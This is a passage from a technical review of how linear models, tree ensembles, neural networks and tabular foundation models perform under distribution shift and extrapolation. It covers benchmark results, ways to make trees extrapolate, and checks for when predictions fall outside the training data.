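| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 66.7 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Income, younger to older people | 0% | 81.5 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 |

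Logistic regression beat all three tree ensembles on four of the seven pairs, and conditional shift was the main problem in all four. These wins seem to support the argument that simple models avoid unstable nonlinear rules, though some of them are weak evidence. The difference for taxi rides is within the variation between runs. In Puerto Rico, 89% of people in the data earned less than $50,000, compared with 59% in California. A model that predicted a low income for everyone in Puerto Rico would therefore have been far more accurate than any of these models.

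Logistic regression's lead in Hawaii may have a similar explanation. Most young adults had not moved in the past year, so a model could reach a high accuracy by rarely predicting a move. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on the two answers, so neglecting the rarer one lowers the score. Across all 50 states used to test the models trained in Mississippi, logistic regression had an average macro-F1 of 0.49, while the tree ensembles averaged 0.53 to 0.59. Always predicting the more common answer would score about 0.42.

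The trees' advantage is much clearer in averages over many targets. WhyShift has 22 settings, most of which test a model on many states. Logistic regression had a higher average accuracy than all three ensembles in only one setting, with taxi data from New York, and the lowest of the four in 18. The choice of target matters a lot in the accident data, where logistic regression trained in California beat the ensembles in Oregon but had an average accuracy of 70% over all 13 target states, compared with 78% to 80% for the ensembles.

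A model can have a smaller shift gap without being much more accurate on the target. Across the seven pairs, logistic regression lost an average of 9.7 percentage points and XGBoost lost 12.5, but their average accuracies on the target were almost identical, at 72.3% and 72.1%.

Unlike most benchmarks, WhyShift has many targets for each source, so it can be used to test whether linear models fail more predictably. In 10 of the 16 settings with at least 13 target states, logistic regression's accuracy varied more between states than any ensemble's. When the models were trained on accident data from California, the standard deviation of its accuracy across states was 15 percentage points, about twice that of the ensembles. Its accuracy in its worst state was only 45%, while no ensemble fell below 65%. Some of this variation reflects how hard each state is to predict, but that affects all the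 models.

### A covariate shift without extrapolation

The last row of the table comes closest to pure covariate shift. Liu and colleagues divided Californians at age 25 and resampled them so that the younger group made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. The older group's density ratio is therefore 4. A training set of 20,000 still includes about 4,000 people from the older group, which is enough for a tree to learn a good deal about them.

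LightGBM did best, and it still led logistic regression by about one percentage point when the researchers made the source 90% young and the target 10% young. This agrees with the theory that local averaging can handle rare inputs if there are enough data.

All the models were about 11 percentage points less accurate on the target than on the source, but they didn't necessarily predict older people's incomes badly. Few young people earn more than $50,000, so their incomes are easier to classify, and even the best possible model could have a shift gap here.

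### Does accuracy on the source predict accuracy on the target?

In TableShift, models that were more accurate on the source data also tended to be more accurate on the target data, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Source accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy.

That figure is of limited use for choosing a model, because part of the pattern arises from some tasks being much easier than others. The change in outcome frequencies is also the same for every model on a given task, so it can't help to choose between them. Linear models are usually less accurate than trees on the source, so they would usually do worse on the target too if they followed the same trend, but TableShift doesn't test this.

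Liu and colleagues compared accuracy on the source with accuracy on the target within individual source-target pairs, using 22 methods with up to 200 configurations each. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variance in target accuracy for the shift in age, and 75% for the shift from 2010 to 2017. In pairs with mainly conditional shift, it explained between 4% and 51%. Choosing the most accurate model on the source is therefore more reliable under covariate shift than under conditional shift, at least in classification tasks like these.

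Regression can behave differently. Kolesnikov trained a standard neural network on each of Wild-Tab's datasets and chose its settings twice, once using validation data from familiar wind speeds or climates and once using validation data from new ones. The table gives the mean absolute error on the final test data, with familiar conditions before the slash and new conditions after it.

| Dataset | Settings chosen on familiar conditions | Settings chosen on new conditions |
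|---|---|---|
| Ship power, synthetic (kW) | 798 / 1,022 | 875 / 932 |
| Ship power, real (kW) | 619 / 2,253 | 996 / 1,576 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.29 / 1.80 | 1.35 / 1.74 |

On all three datasets, the settings that gave lower errors under familiar conditions gave higher errors under new ones. The difference was largest for the real ships, where choosing settings by their error under familiar conditions raised the error under new conditions by 43%.

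Validation on shifted data was not a reliable guide either. Kolesnikov also tried a more elaborate network that turns each numerical input into several features. On the real ship data under new conditions, its validation error was lower than the standard network's (571 kW compared with 628 kW), but its final test error was higher (2,215 kW compared with 1,576 kW). These experiments are a reason not to assume that TableShift's trend applies to regression, though they don't show whether trees or linear models do better.

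### What happens when the test data are more recent

TabReD compares linear models with trees on regression tasks. The table gives results on the most recent part of each dataset. Higher AUC and lower root mean squared error (RMSE) are better.

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurance sales | AUC | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.960 |
| Use of shop discounts | AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
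| Loan defaults | AUC | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| Moscow property prices | RMSE | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| Restaurant cooking time | RMSE | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.482 |
| Grocery delivery time | RMSE | 0.558 | 0.596 | 0.547 |
| Driving time | RMSE | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Air temperature | RMSE | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.47 |

XGBoost beat the linear model on all eight datasets. Its RMSE was 1% to 6% lower on four of the regression tasks and 17% lower on air temperature. The random forest, however, had higher errors than the linear model on property prices and delivery times. XGBoost's average rank over all datasets was 2.9, where 1 is best, compared with 7.8 for the random forest and 8.8 for the linear model. The other two boosting programs also did well, as did a neural network with the same kind of elaborate numerical inputs that failed on Kolesnikov's ship data.

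Rubachev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with random splits to see how splitting by time had affected the results. XGBoost was on average 2.0% better than a standard neural network on random splits but only 0.9% better on splits by time. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to the shift, or that random splits may have inflated their results by putting records from the same period in both the training and test data, as happened with the icebreaker. This comparison did not include the linear model, so it's unclear whether splitting by time also reduced XGBoost's lead over linear regression.

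A neural network that looks up similar training examples lost much more. It was 0.6% better than the standard network on random splits and 2.8% worse on splits by time. One would expect a method that depends on nearby data to do worse on splits by time, although its good result on random splits came mostly from the temperature dataset.

### Tabular foundation models and the current ranking

Tabular foundation models have recently changed the ranking of methods for tabular data. These are neural networks pretrained on a very large number of datasets, many of them artificial. The network takes a table of training examples and a set of new cases, and predicts outcomes for the new cases without further training.

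BeyondArena, published in June 2026, compared three foundation models with eight other methods. At least one foundation model was significantly better than all eight on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. Foundation models did best on small datasets and random splits. Tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on splits by group and on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows.

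Foundation models also seemed weaker on splits by time, mostly because the datasets with such splits were larger. Of these datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. After *Beyond IID* adjusted for size and other properties, splits by time no longer made a significant difference, but splits by group still did.

Tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks are therefore the strongest methods in this benchmark for predictions about new hospitals, countries or customers. The foundation models were at some disadvantage because, unlike the other methods, they were not tuned. The way the benchmark prepared grouped data also disadvantaged one of them, TabPFN-2.6. But the benchmark's creators include developers of several foundation models, so they had no obvious reason to favour trees.

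The type of split can change which method appears best. In the benchmark's own comparison on two of the grouped datasets, the rank correlations between model rankings under a random split and under the proper split were only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks, which were to predict loan repayment, elevated blood lead levels in children, and voting. Two of the models needed too much computing power for the voting data. AUC was generally lower on the target than on the source, by 0.003 to 0.060. Models with a higher AUC on the source tended to have a higher AUC on the target. Loza and colleagues did not run trees or linear models, so their results cannot show whether foundation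 models generalise better than either.

Their loan results also show that the measure of performance matters. On this task, the best boosted trees in TableShift lost 23 percentage points of accuracy, while no foundation model lost more than 0.06 in AUC. These results differ in both the models and the measures used. If far more borrowers default in the target data than in the training data, predicted risks that are too low would reduce accuracy but might barely affect AUC.

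### Why classification hides extrapolation

A flat prediction can be badly wrong in regression without causing any mistakes in classification. The taxi task in WhyShift, for example, is to predict whether a ride will last at least 30 minutes. Suppose the longest training rides take 50 minutes and a new one takes 90. A regression tree that predicts 50 minutes is off by 40, but a classification tree correctly predicts that the ride will last at least 30. Several other tasks turn a number into a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an income exceeds $50,000.

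Measures of classification performance can also hide errors in predicted probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" far beyond the training data is 95%, and a tree predicts 70% while logistic regression predicts 95%. Both models predict "yes", so they are equally accurate, but the tree's average log loss is twice as high (0.40 compared with 0.20).

AUC is also fairly insensitive to flat predictions. A tree may give the same probability to every case beyond its last split, but it can still rank those cases above the others. If a tenth of the cases with each outcome lie beyond the split, only 1% of the pairs that AUC compares have both cases beyond it.

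Extrapolation can still make a classifier fail if the true probability crosses 50% near or beyond the edge of the training data. In the earlier drug example, the tree predicted a risk of about 40% at every dose above the highest in the trial, so it would predict no side effect even at 20 mg. That would be wrong for 98% of patients if the risk kept rising along the logistic curve.

The inputs in these benchmarks also leave little room for extrapolation. In WhyShift, the task on moving home includes only people aged 18 to 35, in both the source and the target. The task on public health insurance includes only people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. Two states may have very different distributions of age and income but still cover the same values.

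Many of the features are categories, such as sex or occupation, which models usually represent with zeros and ones. Such a feature has no values beyond its range, so a linear model has no trend to continue there. A new state may contain new combinations of categories, which can be a form of extrapolation. If an occupation is missing from the training data, neither a linear model nor a tree has any data from which to learn its effect.

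TabReD's regression tasks avoid the problem of yes-or-no outcomes, but their shifts are gradual. The validation and test data on cooking times, for instance, cover only about two weeks. Most orders in that period probably resembled earlier ones, so XGBoost's lead on this task is weak evidence of how well it would predict the cooking time of an order far larger than any in its training data.

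## Can tree ensembles be made to extrapolate?

Plain tree ensembles give flat predictions beyond their last splits because each leaf predicts a constant. A modeller who expects a trend to continue can fit a linear model in each leaf, or fit one linear model first and then train the trees on its residuals. Redefining the inputs or the outcome can also help if it brings new cases within the range of the training data.

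### Lines in the leaves

Quinlan (1992), in *Learning with Continuous Classes*, described a program called M5 that builds model trees, which have linear models where ordinary trees have constants. M5 works in four steps:

1. It grows a tree, choosing the splits that most reduce the standard deviation of the outcomes on each side.
2. At each node it fits a linear regression, using only features that appear in the tree below that node, and drops the features that contribute little.
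3. Working up from the bottom, it replaces the subtree at a node with the node's linear model if the linear model has the lower estimated error.
4. To make a prediction, it blends the leaf's answer with the answers of the models above it.

Two of these steps protect against slopes fitted to very few cases. In step 3, M5 multiplies a model's average training error by (n + ν)/(n − ν), where n is the number of cases and ν the number of parameters. With ten cases the factor is 1.22 for a constant and 1.5 for a line in one feature, so M5 keeps the line only if it reduces the average error by about 19% or more. In step 4, the leaf's prediction gets a weight of n and the prediction of the model above it gets a weight of 15. If a leaf with five cases predicts 40 and the model above it predicts 30, the blended prediction is 32.5.

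Quinlan tested M5 on predicting the activity of 563 drug molecules from 128 features. M5 left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% when its leaves held constants instead of linear models, and 39% for linear regression. He used ordinary cross-validation, so the result shows that linear models in the leaves can improve predictions within the range of the data, but not whether they help beyond it.

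*Gradient Boosting with Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (Shi, Li and Li, 2018) evaluates boosted trees with a linear model in each leaf, but it does not test extrapolation either. The method had the best accuracy on eight of ten datasets in a comparison with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, mostly by small margins. Fitting a linear model in every leaf is also slow. On one dataset, training took 8,444 seconds when each model used all the features, and 405 seconds when the researchers limited each model to five features from the splits above it and reused most of the parent's coefficients.

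LightGBM now offers linear leaves as an option. According to its *Parameters* documentation page, each leaf's linear model includes only the numerical features used for splits in that branch, so predictions within the leaf do not vary with any other feature. Users can also require predictions to rise with a feature, such as house size, but LightGBM does not enforce this when it fits the linear models. The predicted price could therefore still fall with size among the largest houses.

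The lines in neighbouring leaves don't have to meet, so predictions can jump at a split. *ParamBoost* (2026) points out that the method of Shi and colleagues has no mechanism to prevent these jumps. *ParamBoost* instead builds a piecewise polynomial for each feature from trees with a single split.

### Why a leaf's slope can be worse than a constant

Suppose again that y = 2x, with 100 training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, but the outcomes now contain noise. A tree's last leaf runs from 9 to 10 and holds ten points. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error at x = 15 for a constant fitted to that leaf, a line fitted to that leaf, and a line fitted to all 100 points.

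| Standard deviation of the noise | Constant in the leaf | Line in the leaf | Line through all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 11 | 18 | 1.1 |

The line in the leaf predicts badly when the noise is large because ten points within one unit of x give a poor estimate of the slope. The standard error of the slope is about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise. A constant has a slope of zero, which is wrong by 2. Both errors grow in proportion to the distance from the leaf, so at any distance the line is better only if the standard error of its slope is smaller than the true slope, which here requires the noise to have a standard deviation below about 1.8.

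Larger leaves make the fitted line more reliable. If the leaf runs from 8 to 10 and holds 20 points, the standard error of the slope falls by a factor of 2.8, and the line predicts better than the constant even when the noise is 3. By default, LightGBM requires about 20 examples per leaf but does not penalise steep slopes.

Testing within the range of the data would barely reveal a bad slope. A slope that is wrong by 3 in the leaf from 9 to 10 adds at most 1.5 to the error inside the leaf but 16.5 at x = 15.

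### Local linear forests

Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, use a forest to decide which training points are relevant and then fit a line to them. To predict at an input x₀, they give each training example the weight αᵢ that it has in an ordinary forest's prediction. With one feature, they then choose μ and θ to minimise

Σ αᵢ(yᵢ − μ − (xᵢ − x₀)θ)² + λθ².

Here μ is the prediction, θ is the local slope, and λ sets how strongly the method shrinks that slope towards zero. Unlike ordinary trees, these trees fit a ridge regression at each node and choose the split that best explains the remaining errors, so they do not use splits on trends that the final regression can capture.

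Beyond the last split, the forest's weights stop changing, so the predictions follow a straight line. In the y = 2x example, if the weights are spread evenly over noiseless points between 9 and 10, the prediction at x = 15 is 30 when λ is 0 and 24 when λ is 0.1. With a very large λ it is 19, as it would be for a constant leaf. The penalty therefore determines how much of the trend continues. Friedberg and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which measures error only within the range of the data.

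Their theory likewise covers points inside the support. The method helps most clearly near the edge, where a point's neighbours all lie on one side. *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) tested this in simulations of studies that compare people on either side of a cutoff, such as the exam score needed for a scholarship. The forest has to predict at the cutoff, which is the edge of the data for each group. Local linear forests were generally less biased than ordinary ones, and their intervals had better coverage when the true relationship had strong linear trends. These results are good evidence about predictions at the edge, but they provide little evidence about points far beyond it.

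### A line first, then trees

A linear model fitted before the trees can use all the data, rather than only the data in one leaf. Zhang and colleagues do this in their regression-enhanced random forest. They first fit a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets some of them to zero. They then train a forest on the lasso's errors and add the two predictions together.

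Suppose y = 2x + cos(2πx), without noise, and the training inputs run from 0 to 10. The least-squares line is exactly y = 2x, which leaves only the cosine term for the forest to fit. In the table, the forests have very small leaves, and the tree with linear leaves has leaves half a unit wide.

| x | Truth | Line alone | Forest alone | Line, then forest | Tree with linear leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
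| 5.5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 15.5 | 30 | 31 | 21 | 32 | 59 |
| 100.5 | 200 | 201 | 21 | 202 | 642 |

The hybrid is accurate within the training range and never off by more than 2 beyond it, but the forest helps only inside the range. Beyond x = 10 it adds a constant 1, the height of the wiggle at the edge, which raises the mean squared error from 0.5 for the line alone to 1.5. The tree with linear leaves does worst because its last leaf covers a stretch where the wiggle is rising, so even without noise its slope is 6.9, compared with 2 for the overall trend.

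The line needs to be fitted before the forest. A forest fitted first would capture both the trend and the wiggle within the training range, so a line fitted to its errors would be almost flat.

Gradient boosting can work in the same way if it starts from a fitted line instead of the mean outcome. With squared error, this is the same as fitting the boosted trees to the line's errors. In classification, boosting can start from the log-odds of a logistic regression, but the probabilities then approach 0 or 1 as inputs move away from the training data, as they do for logistic regression alone.

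Zhang and colleagues tested their hybrid on three simulated relationships, with and without a shift in one feature. It had a lower error than an ordinary forest in all six settings. It also beat the lasso except when the whole relationship was linear, where the two were very close. The shift was severe, with about two thirds of the test cases having a value above 0.8 for the shifted feature, while a training set of 1,000 would usually contain no such value. However, in all three relationships the effect of that feature was exactly linear when the other features were held fixed, so the simulations satisfied the hybrid's assumption about the trend.

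They also predicted the strength of concrete, which is a harder test because nobody knows the true relationship. In one version, they trained on mixtures with a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and tested on the rest, and the hybrid again did far better than the forest. This may be partly because they added the ratio itself as a feature, based on an engineering rule that strength is roughly proportional to it. In the 2026 alloy study, a linear forest also beat an ordinary one, but it didn't beat XGBoost.

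The main drawback is tuning. Zhang and colleagues searched 600 combinations of settings, each of which requires training several forests. Cross-validation also chose a much heavier lasso penalty for the hybrid than for the lasso alone, averaging 1.0 compared with 0.08 on the concrete data. This is probably because the forest can make up for a missing trend within the range of the training data. It can't do so outside that range, so a heavier penalty makes the hybrid extrapolate a flatter trend.

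*Progression* (2024) proposes another hybrid, which uses a random forest for inputs within the sample range and a formula for inputs beyond it. It joins the two at the boundary and estimates the formula with methods from the statistics of extreme events. With several features, it requires their effects to add up without interactions.

### Changing the outcome

Sometimes the modeller can make a tree ensemble extrapolate by changing only what it predicts. Suppose a crop's yield rises by 2 units a year, from 100 to 118 over ten years. A forest that predicts yield from the year cannot forecast more than 118. If it predicts the change from the previous year instead, every training outcome is 2, and so is every prediction. Adding these changes to the last known yield gives 120 for the next year and 128 for the fifth year ahead.

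This method, called differencing, works because predicting the same change every year produces a straight line in the level. If yields stop rising after year ten, the forecast keeps rising, so the five-year forecast is 10 units too high. Updating the forecast each year with the latest yield reduces the error, and each one-year forecast is then at most 2 units too high.

Differencing also makes the data noisier. If weather adds independent noise to each year's yield, the change between two years contains the noise of both, which doubles the noise variance. A forecast that starts from an unusually good year will also be too high in every later year. Detrending reduces these problems by fitting a line to all the years and training the forest on the residuals. This is the earlier hybrid with the year as the linear model's only feature.

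Ratios work in a similar way. The largest house in the four invented sales had 140 m² and sold for 320 thousand, or about 2.3 thousand per square metre. A forest trained on price per square metre could use that figure for a house of 500 m² and predict 1,143 thousand, whereas a forest trained on price cannot go above 320 thousand. But a constant price per square metre means price is proportional to size. The fitted line, 100 + 1.6 × area, includes a fixed 100 thousand and gives 900 thousand for the same house, so if the line is right, the ratio overshoots by 243 thousand.

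Transforming the outcome does not always help. A forest trained on the logarithm of the price still predicts a constant value beyond its last split, and converting the prediction back to a price leaves it constant.

### Changing the inputs

Rescaling the inputs can remove the need to extrapolate. Suppose cool air can hold 10 g of water vapour per kilogram and warm air 20 g. Warm air with 16 g is outside the range of the cool-climate data, but its relative humidity is 80%, the same as cool air with 8 g. If clouds and rain depend on relative humidity in the same way in both climates, a model trained on the cool climate can apply what it learned to the warm one.

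Suppose the relationship has the form f(x) = g(s(x)), where s is a known rescaling. An input x can then lie outside the source support while s(x) lies within the range of the rescaled training inputs. In that case, the model only has to learn g, and it has training data in the range where it needs to predict.

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) tested this on the small-scale processes that climate models cannot simulate directly. They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, temperature with a measure of how buoyant rising air would be, and the heat carried by evaporation with a quantity that depends mainly on wind. They trained models on a simulated ocean-covered planet and tested them on the same planet with a surface 8 °C warmer. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

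| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 |

With raw inputs, the neural network was more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate but had almost three times linear regression's error in the warm one. Rescaling the inputs made the network the more accurate model in the warm climate too. In the warm tropics, its error was then within about 25% of the error of a network trained directly on the warm climate.

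The same reasoning applies to forests and boosted trees, which predict best where they have nearby training data, although Beucler and colleagues did not include them in these tests. But the method depends on knowing the right rescaling. The researchers ranked candidate rescalings by how well each worked in a climate 4 °C warmer than the training one, so they used some evidence from beyond the training range. The rescaling of evaporation was less effective over land. On a planet with continents but a cold climate like the one in training, the rescaled network had an error of 297, compared with 242 for linear regression with raw inputs.

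### Wider intervals from Gaussian processes

Some researchers mainly want a model whose uncertainty intervals widen beyond the training data. They start from Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up many small trees and draws many plausible versions of the whole set, whose spread measures uncertainty. BART's intervals, like those of other tree methods, barely widen beyond the training range.

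*Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) changes only how the fitted trees predict. For each tree, the algorithm finds the leaf that contains the new input and checks whether the input is within the range of most of that leaf's training data. If so, it uses the leaf's constant. Otherwise, it draws a value from a Gaussian process fitted to up to 100 training points in the leaf, using only the features on which inputs fall outside the range. It then adds up the trees' contributions. *GP-BART* (2022) instead fits the model with a Gaussian process in every leaf.

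Wang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated relationships, using ten features, 200 training examples and test inputs 1.5 times as spread out as the training inputs. The table gives results for test points outside the training range, where the intervals should have covered 90% of outcomes.

| True relationship | Coverage, BART | Coverage, with Gaussian processes | Error, BART | Error, with Gaussian processes |
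|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58% | 82% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum of three features | 77% | 87% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sine wave plus polynomial | 62% | 71% | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Curve in the distance from a fixed point | 30% | 47% | 13.1 | 10.6 |

The Gaussian processes improved coverage and accuracy every time, but on the last relationship the intervals still missed more than half of the outcomes. Wang and colleagues did not include linear regression, but by the trace formula, its typical error on the linear relationship, averaged over all test inputs, would have been about a third of the noise in a single outcome.

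The intervals also eventually stop widening. Far from the data, each Gaussian process returns to the leaf's constant, and its variance approaches the variance of the training outcomes divided by the number of trees. Across all the trees, the extra uncertainty is at most about one standard deviation of the training outcomes. In the y = 2x example that standard deviation is 5.8, so at x = 200 a 90% interval would run from about 10 to 30, while the true value is 400.

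### Do neural networks extrapolate better?

Many neural networks continue a trend without modification. Their basic unit, a ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough along any straight line from the origin, each unit stays in one of these two cases, so the network's output changes at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the networks' predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Along lines from the origin, a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variance in the predictions. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the difference between the slope at a distance t and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

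The slope can differ between directions and is not always right. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network recovers a linear relationship, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some features to only positive or only negative values, or held one constant, the error became much larger. Linear regression doesn't need data in every direction. If each patient took either drug A or drug B, it can still estimate a slope for each dose and add the two effects. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network can predict the combined effect, because no patient in the data took both drugs.

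The networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Units with a different shape helped only when that shape resembled the true relationship, as when networks built from tanh units learned a tanh function. Xu and colleagues suggest building the known nonlinear part of a problem into the network or its inputs, so that the network has to learn only the linear part. Rescaling the climate inputs relies on a similar idea.

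A network's slope also depends on how it is trained. In the climate experiments, Beucler and colleagues also trained the raw-input network with two standard techniques against overfitting. This raised its error in the warm climate from 2,167 to 3,225 but lowered its error on the cold planet with continents from 1,098 to 258. The two versions had similar errors in the training climate, so comparing them there would have revealed little about either difference.

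### What the remedies assume

If the relationship y = 2x levels off at 20, as in the earlier example, a tree with linear leaves and a linear fit followed by a forest are both as wrong as linear regression. Adding a trend to a tree ensemble makes it more accurate if the trend continues, but removes the flat prediction that would limit its error if the trend stops.

Each remedy makes a different assumption. Linear leaves continue the slope at the edge of the data, while fitting a line first continues the average slope. Differencing assumes that recent changes will continue, and ratios assume proportionality. Rescaling the inputs does not require a linear relationship, but it fails if the outcome also depends on something the rescaling removes. Wang and colleagues write that extrapolation "always requires a leap of faith". In 1992, Quinlan noted that model trees can predict values outside the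 range of the training outcomes, and he left open whether this was an advantage or a cause for concern.

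## How can one tell in advance which model will hold up?

The choice between a linear model and a tree ensemble rests on an assumption about what happens beyond the training data. Before any target outcomes arrive, an analyst can check how unusual the target inputs are. These checks can show that a prediction is risky, but evidence about which model will have the smaller error has to come from outcomes, such as those from earlier shifts.

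### Range, hull and distance checks

The simplest check is whether each feature of a new case falls within its range in the training data. This check misses new combinations of familiar values, such as a patient who takes two drugs together when patients in the training data took only one or the other.

A convex hull check catches some of these combinations. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made this check practical for many features. Instead of working out the shape of the hull, they test whether the new case x is a weighted average of the training cases:

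x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds such weights or shows that none exist, usually within seconds.

King and Zeng applied the check to data that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. They took 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and switched every autocracy to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy. Only 28% of the altered records were inside the hull of the real ones. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was not.

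Because a hull can contain regions with no data, they also measured the distance between cases. They divided the difference between two cases on each feature by that feature's range, then averaged over the features. When they changed autocracies to full democracies, on average only 2.4% of the real records were within a distance of 0.1 of the altered case.

With many features, the hull check flags almost every new case, while the distance check can miss real extrapolation because it averages over features. Suppose a house's area exceeds that of the largest training house by half the range of areas in the training data, but the two houses match on the other 19 features. The average distance between them is only 0.5/20 = 0.025.

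A well-specified linear model can be accurate far outside the hull, so a warning from either check does not mean that every model will fail. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to a critique of these checks, argues that the checks are preferable when researchers are unsure of the correct formula, as they usually are.

### The area of applicability

Scientists who map soils or vegetation often train a model on a few sampled locations and then predict everywhere else. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the area where a model's cross-validation error should still apply, on average. It has four steps:

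1. Put all features on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the fitted model. Here, importance is the increase in error when the feature's values are shuffled.
2. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index. If the distances are 2.46 and 2.29, for example, the index is 1.07.
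3. Calculate the same index for every training point, using the nearest point from a different cross-validation fold.
4. Set a threshold from these training values, and exclude new locations that exceed it.

Meyer and Pebesma originally set the threshold at the 95th percentile. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, gives a later version, which is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

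Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks with random forests. With the original threshold, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, while the error outside was much larger. In one example with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

The area also depends on how the analyst cross-validates. In another example, the 500 training points came in 50 clusters. Cross-validation on random points gave an error of 0.021, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Both estimates were close to the true errors in their respective areas, 0.024 and 0.043, but random cross-validation gave a much smaller area.

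These tests favoured the method because the outcomes were a clear, unchanging function of the features, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma also note that taking the logarithm of a feature can change the area considerably, even though it leaves a forest's fit unchanged. They add that the index treats a location near one isolated training point like a location surrounded by points at the same distance. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training points within the threshold distance.

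Weighting features by importance reduces the problem of irrelevant features, but it may miss a large change in a feature that barely varied in the source data. Shuffling such a feature barely changes the error, so it gets almost no weight.

An analyst could calculate the area of applicability separately for a linear model and a forest. Where the two areas overlap, the model with the lower cross-validation error is the sensible choice. Outside both, neither model's cross-validation error is a reliable guide. Meyer and Pebesma tested only forests, so they did not establish whether this rule picks the better model.

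### Training a classifier to recognise the target

Another check is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Fries and colleagues used this check to measure the shifts in their ecosystem data. They trained boosted trees on half of the inputs from each distribution and tested them on the other half. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier cannot tell the two distributions apart, and 100% means it separates them completely. Accuracy was lowest for later years, higher for new sites and highest for warm sites.

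The classifier can be highly accurate even when prediction will not be difficult. It may be using a feature that has no effect on the outcome, or combining many small shifts. Suppose 100 independent, normally distributed features each shift by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best possible classifier is then right 84% of the time, compared with 54% using only one feature, even though each feature still covers much the same values as before.

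A classifier made of trees is also a poor measure of distance from the training data. Like any tree ensemble, it gives the same output everywhere beyond its last split, so it may score houses of 200 m² and 500 m² as equally unusual.

### Has the relationship changed as well?

Fries and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to look for conditional shift. Their procedure compares errors on similar inputs from the source and the target:

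1. Train the classifier to estimate s(x), the probability that an input x comes from the target.
2. Discard source cases with s(x) below 0.1 and target cases with s(x) above 0.9, because they have too few counterparts in the other distribution.
3. Train a prediction model on a separate part of the source data.
4. Weight each remaining target case by (1 − s(x))/s(x), so that the target inputs resemble the source inputs.
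5. Compare the model's error on unused source data with its weighted error on the target.

If the relationship between inputs and outcome has not changed, the source and target errors should be about equal. The table gives the percentage increase from source to target. The figure after the slash comes from a variant that weights both datasets towards the inputs they share.

| Flux | Later years | New sites | Warm sites |
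|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 14 / 13 | 8 / 6 | 21 / 17 |
| Gross primary productivity | 14 / 12 | 17 / 11 | 2 / 8 |
| Net ecosystem exchange | 9 / 8 | 9 / 5 | 3 / 7 |

All the figures are positive, but their order depends on the weighting. For net ecosystem exchange, warm sites had the smallest increase under the main method and new sites had the smallest under the variant. Some of the increase may also come from how the source data were split. Fries and colleagues appear to have split them by hour, so many of the hours left out of training had close neighbours in the training data, which would make the source error look too low.

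The procedure cannot detect a change among the cases it discards. In the earlier house-price example, large houses made up 2% of source sales and 40% of target sales. With equal numbers of sales from each district, s(x) for a large house is 40/42, or about 0.95. Step 2 would therefore discard every large house in the target, although the source contains some.

The comparison also requires target outcomes, so an analyst cannot run it until some arrive. It does not show whether a linear model or trees will hold up better, but it helps show how far to trust source accuracy, which was a much weaker guide under conditional shift in WhyShift.

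### Validation that imitates the shift

An analyst can also imitate the expected shift by holding out part of the source data and comparing how well each model predicts it. The held-out part can be the latest year if the model will be used on future years, or whole hospitals if it will be used on new hospitals. If inputs will fall outside the training range, the analyst can hold out the rows with the highest or lowest values of a feature.

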